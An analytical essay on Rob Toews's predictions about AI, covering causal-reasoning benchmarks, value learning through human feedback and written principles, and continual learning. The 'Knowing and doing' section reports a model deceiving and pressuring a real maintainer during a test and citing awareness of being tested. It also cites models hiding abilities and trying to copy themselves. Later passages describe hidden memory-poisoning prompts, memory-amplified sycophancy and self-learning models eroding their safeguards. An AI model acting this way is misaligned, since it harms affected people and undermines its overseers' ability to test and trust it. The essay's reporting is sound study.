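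Theory gives us a reason to expect capable agents to have some grasp of what their actions cause. *General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that any agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. The proof shows how to extract this model from the agent's choices. Suppose an action works only some of the time, and the agent can choose between two goals: that the action works at most $k$ times in $n$ tries, or that it works more than $k$ times. A competent agent picks the more likely goal, so we can estimate how often the action works from the value of $k$ at which the agent switches. This is a probability under intervention, Pearl's second level. The proof assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment, and it doesn't apply to agents that look only one step ahead. It also doesn't show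 that any existing agent is competent enough to qualify.

In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested existing ones. In the harder part of their benchmark, the output of a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has dropped. The agent may run 15 experiments on about 25 controls before it recommends a fix. The researchers assigned the causal roles at random, so having read about greenhouses doesn't help, and they set traps, such as a control that improves the reported output but not the real one. To pass, the agent must explain the cause correctly and recommend a fix that delivers at least 90% of the benefit of the best one available.

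GPT-6 Astra did best of the 12 models, passing in 43% of cases. GPT-6.1 Sol passed in 32%, Claude Opus 5.5 in 17% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in under 4%. The easier part also lets the agent experiment, but the question names the cause and effect to investigate. In that part, nine of 17 models got at least 96% of the basic questions right in their best set-up.

The agents therefore struggled mainly to work out what to test. In one run, GPT-6 Astra tried the right controls in the right direction in 89% of cases but found a working fix in only half, usually because it lacked a second control or the right dose. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems that had two independent faults. Poor note-keeping explains some of this. Astra's pass rate rose from 41% to 56% when it could see the full record of its work instead of only its latest result and its own notes. A simple script using an older technique,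 which ranks the controls by their correlation with the output and then tests them, found a working fix in 51% of cases, compared with an average of 53% for Astra, although it couldn't explain its fixes well.

Toews's claim that machine learning was not equipped even to understand the rooster question is no longer true of the best models. They can answer such questions and run experiments to settle them, but they still investigate unreliably when nobody tells them where to look.

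### Tay and the case against rules

Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Toews called amoral, was praising Hitler and abusing feminists within hours of its release, and Microsoft took it down. According to Toews, Tay repeated toxic language from its training data and the internet and had no way to judge it.

Much the same reply applies here as for causes. People write constantly about what is wrong and why, so a model trained on text can learn to produce moral judgements too. But someone who asks whether a drug works mainly wants the right answer. A correct judgement is less useful in ethics, because a machine that can explain why fraud is wrong may still commit it.

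Toews rejected a list of forbidden words for the same reason he rejected Cyc's rules. People can do harm in polite language, and human values are vague and sometimes conflict.

He found inverse reinforcement learning more promising. Stuart Russell, Andrew Ng, Pieter Abbeel and others developed it in the early 2000s. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, the rule that assigns rewards. The inverse method looks for the reward function that would explain human behaviour, and the machine then adopts that function as its goal.

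This runs into a problem much like the rooster's, because different values can produce the same behaviour. Someone who eats cake while on a diet may care more about cake than about health, or may care more about health but be weak-willed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that we can't infer people's values from their behaviour unless we assume something about how they fall short of rationality, even if we always prefer the simplest explanation.

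### Human feedback and written principles

Instead of watching people live their lives, AI laboratories mostly asked them for their opinion. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI did this with GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. Raters compare different answers to the same request $x$. A second network then learns to give each answer $y$ a score $r(x, y)$ that predicts the raters' choices:

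$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

Developers then train the language model further to produce answers that score highly. This method is related to the one Toews favoured, since both infer a reward function from human choices. The choices are easier to interpret here, because people are explicitly judging the model's own output. But raters can only judge how an answer looks to them, so flattery or a plausible falsehood can score well.

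Anthropic added written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues (2022) had a model criticize and rewrite its own answers using a short list of principles. They then had a model, in place of human raters, judge which of two answers was less harmful according to those principles. Toews had dismissed rules, and his argument holds against word filters, which apply them mechanically. It does not hold against principles that a language model interprets, because the model can apply an instruction to avoid harm to a case that nobody foresaw. He was right, though, that no set of rules would guarantee good behaviour.

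### Knowing and doing

Pearl had suggested to Quanta Magazine that people might recognize a machine as capable of evil if it consistently ignored the parts of its software that maintain norms of behaviour. Tay had no such norms to ignore, but a case closer to Pearl's description appeared in 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported the case that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. During a cybersecurity test in July, with internet access on and the cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

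The institute then replayed the scenario. When asked separately, the model often called such an attack harmful, but it kept attacking, and did so no less often when the testers told it the target was a real, unrelated person. It evidently had the moral knowledge that Toews found missing in Tay, but that knowledge didn't control what it did. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*.

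Toews predicted that the first real AI safety incident would happen in 2025. That December, he marked the prediction wrong because nobody had publicly reported one. He considered a case in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude to break into organizations, but he ruled it out because Claude was pursuing goals its users had set. In a true incident, he wrote, an AI system would act on its own goals against its users' intentions, for instance by hiding its abilities, secretly copying itself to another server, or manipulating people.

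Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research had already reported in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (December 2024) that models hid their abilities and tried to copy themselves in staged tests. So Toews's verdict holds only if staged tests are excluded.

The UK case is harder to set aside, because the project and its maintainer were real, and manipulating people is on Toews's list. It's less clear that the goal was the model's own, since the testers had given it a task and it may have attacked only to complete it. If so, the attack would not be a true incident on a strict reading of Toews's definition. But that reading would also exclude an agent that did enormous damage while carrying out an ordinary assignment. Toews himself warned of that danger in 2021, when he quoted the writer Brian Christian comparing AI's users to the sorcerer's apprentice, who gives an obedient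 force its instructions and then can't stop it.

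## Learning after deployment

Toews later stressed continual learning more than the other three gaps on his 2021 list. When he wrote the list, he seemed fairly relaxed about it, calling recent progress encouraging and pointing to Lilt's translation system.

Two years later, in *Transformers Revolutionized AI. What Will Replace Them?* (2023), he listed the problem among the weaknesses of the transformer. His main complaint was how much computation transformers need. They compare every word in a text with every other word, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the work. Later in the column, he called the inability to learn after training "an additional limitation". As a possible remedy, he described liquid neural networks, which Ramin Hasani and Daniela Rus's team at MIT modelled on the brain of a tiny worm. By his account, their weights vary with the input instead of staying constant.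 One of these networks drove a car on public roads with only 19 neurons and 253 parameters, but the design worked only on data that unfolds over time.

In March 2025 Toews devoted a column to the problem, *The Gaping Hole In Today's AI Capabilities*. He was impressed by the new reasoning models, but he wrote that true human-level AI would "remain elusive" until AI could keep learning. He complained that many people in the industry didn't recognize the shortcoming because they were so used to training a model once and freezing it. Later that year he discussed the subject on Radical's podcast with his colleague Molly Welch. The announcement, *The Curse of Catastrophic Forgetting and the Quest to Build AI Systems*, said, slightly more cautiously, that a solution "may be the most critical step" towards human-level AI.

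None of Toews's predictions for 2026, which Radical excerpted in *10 AI Predictions For 2026*, is about continual learning. He mentions it only when guessing what Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's secretive company, might be working on. He names continual learning and AI that builds better AI as obvious candidates and says both address "fundamental shortcomings" of current systems, but he bets on something stranger. So he still thought the inability to learn after deployment was a real shortcoming, but he no longer singled it out, and a subject he had called overlooked nine months earlier was now "buzzy".

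### Catastrophic forgetting with one weight

It may seem odd that developers don't simply leave the training switched on. The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, and a network with a single weight $w$ is enough to show how it happens. Suppose its errors on two tasks are

$$L_A(w) = (w-1)^2, \qquad L_B(w) = (w+1)^2$$

Training on task A moves $w$ to 1, where the loss on A is 0. Training on task B then moves $w$ to −1, which raises the loss on A to 4. Nothing in B's loss keeps $w$ near 1.

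One remedy is to add a penalty for moving $w$ away from its old value, so that training on B minimizes $(w+1)^2 + k(w-1)^2$. The minimum is at $w = (k-1)/(k+1)$. With $k=1$, this gives $w=0$ and a loss of 1 on each task. With $k=3$, it gives $w=0.5$, a loss of 0.25 on A and a loss of 2.25 on B. No single value of $w$ suits both tasks, so the penalty can only shift loss from one to the other.

Real networks have billions of weights, and many different settings may do the same job equally well. We can see why this helps by adding a second weight $v$ that matters only to task B. Task B's loss becomes $(w+v+1)^2$, so $w=1$ and $v=-2$ solve both tasks perfectly. Whether training on B finds this solution depends on the penalty. The table shows where training ends up starting from $w=1$ and $v=0$, with $k=1$ wherever there is a penalty.

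| Training on B | $w$ | $v$ | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal penalty for moving either weight | 0.33 | −0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Penalty for moving $w$ only | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The trick is to know which weights to hold in place. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a way to work this out, called elastic weight consolidation. While the network learns task B, it minimizes

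$$L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - a_i)^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the $i$-th weight, $a_i$ is its value after training on A, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. $F_i$ estimates how sharply the loss on A would rise if that weight moved. It comes from the Fisher information, which near a minimum equals the second derivative of the loss. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight back toward $a_i$, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more to A. In the example above, $F$ is 2 for $w$ and 0 for $v$, so with $\lambda=1$ the formula gives the last row of the table.

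Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels differently for each new task. With ordinary training, the network forgot old tasks, and penalizing changes to every weight equally left it too little freedom to learn new ones. With elastic weight consolidation, it remembered old tasks and learned new ones. They also trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. Without the method, the agent's total stayed below 1 out of 10 because it never learned to play more than one game. With it, the agent learned several, although it also had a few parameters reserved for each game. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a paper of the same title and again found much less forgetting, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

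Forgetting could therefore be reduced, at least in small networks with clearly separate tasks. But a chatbot in use gets a stream of conversations, and nobody marks which parts are true or worth keeping. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, says in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve. No one has demonstrated this yet.

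### Fine-tuning, retrieval, context and notes

Developers have several ways around the problem. A shop might want its AI assistant to know that refunds over $500 need a manager's approval. The shop could train the model further on examples of the rule (fine-tuning). It could store its policies in a database and have software add the relevant passage to each question (retrieval-augmented generation). An employee could explain the rule at the start of a conversation (in-context learning). Or the assistant could write a note for the software to load at the start of every later session.

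| Method | What changes | What lasts | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a small set of added ones | The new weights | Can overwrite old abilities; needs money and expertise |
| Retrieval | A database outside the model | The stored documents | Finds the wrong passage more often, and more slowly, as the database grows |
| In-context learning | Only the model's input | Nothing, once the session ends | Costs more as the input grows, and answers can get worse |
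| Written memory | Text files that the model reads later | The files | The model may save the wrong things or misuse what it saved |

Most of the drawbacks given here for fine-tuning, retrieval and in-context learning are from Welch's *The Promise and Perils of Continual Learning*, a 2026 post for Radical. Low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones. Transformer compares this to putting a sticky note in a cookbook. Notes work for small changes, but turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of them.

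Toews also overstated what an update requires when he wrote in 2025 that a model typically has to be trained again from scratch to gain new knowledge. Developers can instead fine-tune an existing model, mixing in old data to limit forgetting. But they can't yet let a model learn safely from each conversation as it happens.

Other people can tamper with written memory. Microsoft researchers found more than fifty prompts from 31 companies hidden in "Summarize with AI" buttons, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The prompts were instructions for the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first.

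Memory may also make a model too agreeable. In *How personalized context quietly degrades AI accuracy* (2026), the AI company Writer reported that memory systems amplify sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's views at the expense of accuracy. Zep, which sells memory software, replied that Writer had told the model to answer "solely" from its memories and had used a memory tool that discarded the assistant's side of the conversation. Zep has an interest in the answer, but its objection is reasonable, since an assistant normally sees the live conversation as well as its memories.

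### How Toews's examples fared

Lilt had chosen an easy case, because its human reviewers supplied the right answer every time and the task was always translation, so the company didn't have to decide what its system should learn. Liquid networks haven't replaced the transformer in the leading language models. Even on Toews's description, it isn't clear that they would let a model keep learning after deployment, because a weight that varies with the current input doesn't necessarily retain anything once that input is gone.

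The same doubt applies to Transformer², a method from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. It was one of two examples in the March 2025 column, according to News Minimalist's summary, *AI models may learn continuously, improving adaptability*. Transformer² adapts a model to its current task by combining sets of adjustments that Sakana trained in advance. This makes the model more flexible but doesn't give it a lasting memory.

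The other example was Writer, a company in which Toews had a direct interest. Writer (2024) announced on November 12, 2024, that Radical had co-led a $200 million investment in the company and that Toews would join its board. Eight days later, Writer's chief technology officer, Waseem AlShikh, described a new kind of model in *Introducing self-evolving models* (2024). Each layer has a pool of memory, and the model estimates its uncertainty about new information and stores what is unfamiliar. For example, if a user mentions that a new phone has "adaptive screen brightness", the model can use that fact in later conversations without retraining.

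AlShikh said that Writer was testing these models only internally. HFS Research's *Writer's self-learning LLM highlights new emphasis on cutting the costs* described them as in beta with two customers. In July 2025 Writer hired Dan Bikel as its first head of AI and made self-evolving models one of his several research areas. Welch's 2026 post counts them among the first commercial uses of continual learning.

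There is little public sign of that. Self-evolving models appear only once in Writer's list of its own research, *Advancing AI for the enterprise*, in the original 2024 announcement. In August 2026 the company released a new flagship, Palmyra X6, which it made by further training GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. SiliconANGLE's *Writer launches major agentic AI improvements with Palmyra X6 flagship model* (2026) describes "Playbooks and Skills", reusable workflows and instructions that employees write and share, but doesn't mention self-evolution. So Writer's main product seems to rely on written instructions, one of the substitutes that Toews considered inadequate.

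Toews's financial interest also goes beyond one company. The podcast announcement promised that continual learning would create "unprecedented competitive moats" (advantages that rivals can't easily copy), which is a very attractive prospect for an investor in AI companies. Welch explains that today's models are largely interchangeable, but a customer who had spent months teaching one product would have to start again with another.

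Toews may still be right, and he named the same gap in 2021, before he joined Radical or had any stake in Writer. But the moat depends on where the learning is stored. A customer can copy a folder of notes into a competitor's product, but knowledge stored in a vendor's weights stays with the vendor, so investors have a reason to hope that notes won't be enough.

### Must the weights change?

Researchers disagree about this too. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed argue for changing the weights in a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They say the world is vastly more complicated than any model of it, so every model is a rough approximation and has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it operates in. Javed's example is people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are.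 At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to do it by watching their feet, and it's hard to imagine a written note having the same effect.

Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His solution starts with giving each weight its own step size, so that some weights change quickly and others hardly at all. This resembles elastic weight consolidation, which also slows changes to some weights more than others. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way, so they also have a commercial interest in the approach.

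The opposite case appears in *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay which argues that long context, good summaries and detailed documentation can do most of the work. After each task, the model writes a few short memories, which stay in its input, and a longer account, which it can look up. Suppose the model can read a million tokens (words or fragments of words) at once and needs half of that for the task at hand. If it does ten tasks a day and saves 1,000 tokens from each, the remaining space lasts

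$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 - 500{,}000}{10 \times 1{,}000} = 50 \text{ days}$$

By then, the essay suggests, a better model may be available to inherit the notes and compress them. People need to store lasting knowledge in their brains because their working memory holds only about ten things. A model that can hold several novels at once may not have the same need. Existing memory features work poorly, according to the essay, because models weren't yet good at writing notes for their successors. It proposes training them to do this by rewarding notes that help a later copy of the model.

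Much of the disagreement is about what people learn on the job. Notes should work well if it's mostly facts, such as who approves refunds or where the files are, but they may fail if it's mostly skill and judgement, because you can know a rule without being good at applying it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* partly concedes this, since it expects real gains in intelligence to come only with the next generation of models.

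People at leading laboratories have been more optimistic than Toews. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that continual learning might not be as difficult as it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought scaling up existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning anyway.

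Changing a model's weights while it is in use is an old idea. *Dynamic Evaluation* recounts that Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues did this with small language models in 2010, training the network a little further on each piece of text it had just processed. A recent method called TTT-E2E similarly trains a transformer on a long document during inference, compressing the contents into the weights. *Learning Long Context at Inference* reports that accuracy held steady and the time per step stayed constant as the text grew. The method is a good way to process a long document, but these results don't show that a model can build up skills over months of work.

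Google's Nested Learning is more ambitious. In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) treat a model as a set of nested learning problems. Some parts of the network change quickly to take in new information, while others change slowly to preserve earlier learning. Their test model, HOPE, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. But its largest version had only 1.3 billion parameters, and the benchmarks didn't test whether it could learn new skills in real use. Liu told *Transformer* that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less".

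Other results suggest that notes and weights work better together. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues improved a model's written instructions and its weights at the same time. The instructions held the details of each task, which left less for the weights to learn. Compared with reinforcement learning on the weights alone, the method needed as little as a third of the training examples, and the model's output probabilities moved up to 70% less from the original model's. When the tasks changed during training, the combined method kept learning each new one, while weight-only training stalled. The figures are best cases, but they are evidence against treating notes and weights as alternatives.

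The leading assistants of 2026 have mostly kept the same weights between releases and drawn information about a particular user from the conversation, retrieval or saved memories. The coding company Cursor is a partial exception. It collects data from many users and updates its models in batches, as often as every five hours. Javed accepts this as continual learning but calls it inefficient, because one user can't teach the model something specific without competing with everyone else.

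The notes are still a weak point. In the ACED experiments, GPT-6 Astra did markedly better with the full record of its work than with only its latest result and its own notes. This supports the case for long context, but it also shows that one of the best models of 2026 left useful information out of its notes.

Even if developers solve forgetting, they have another reason to keep the weights fixed. The safety tests they run before release may no longer apply once the model changes. Chan warns in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* that many methods of evaluation and alignment assume a single, static model. Writer ran into this problem early with its self-evolving models. AlShikh reported that after learning from the web, they scored 21.3% on a benchmark of how well models recognize safety risks, compared with 66.7% for conventional models. The self-evolving models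 seemed to have learned to override the safeguards from their original training.
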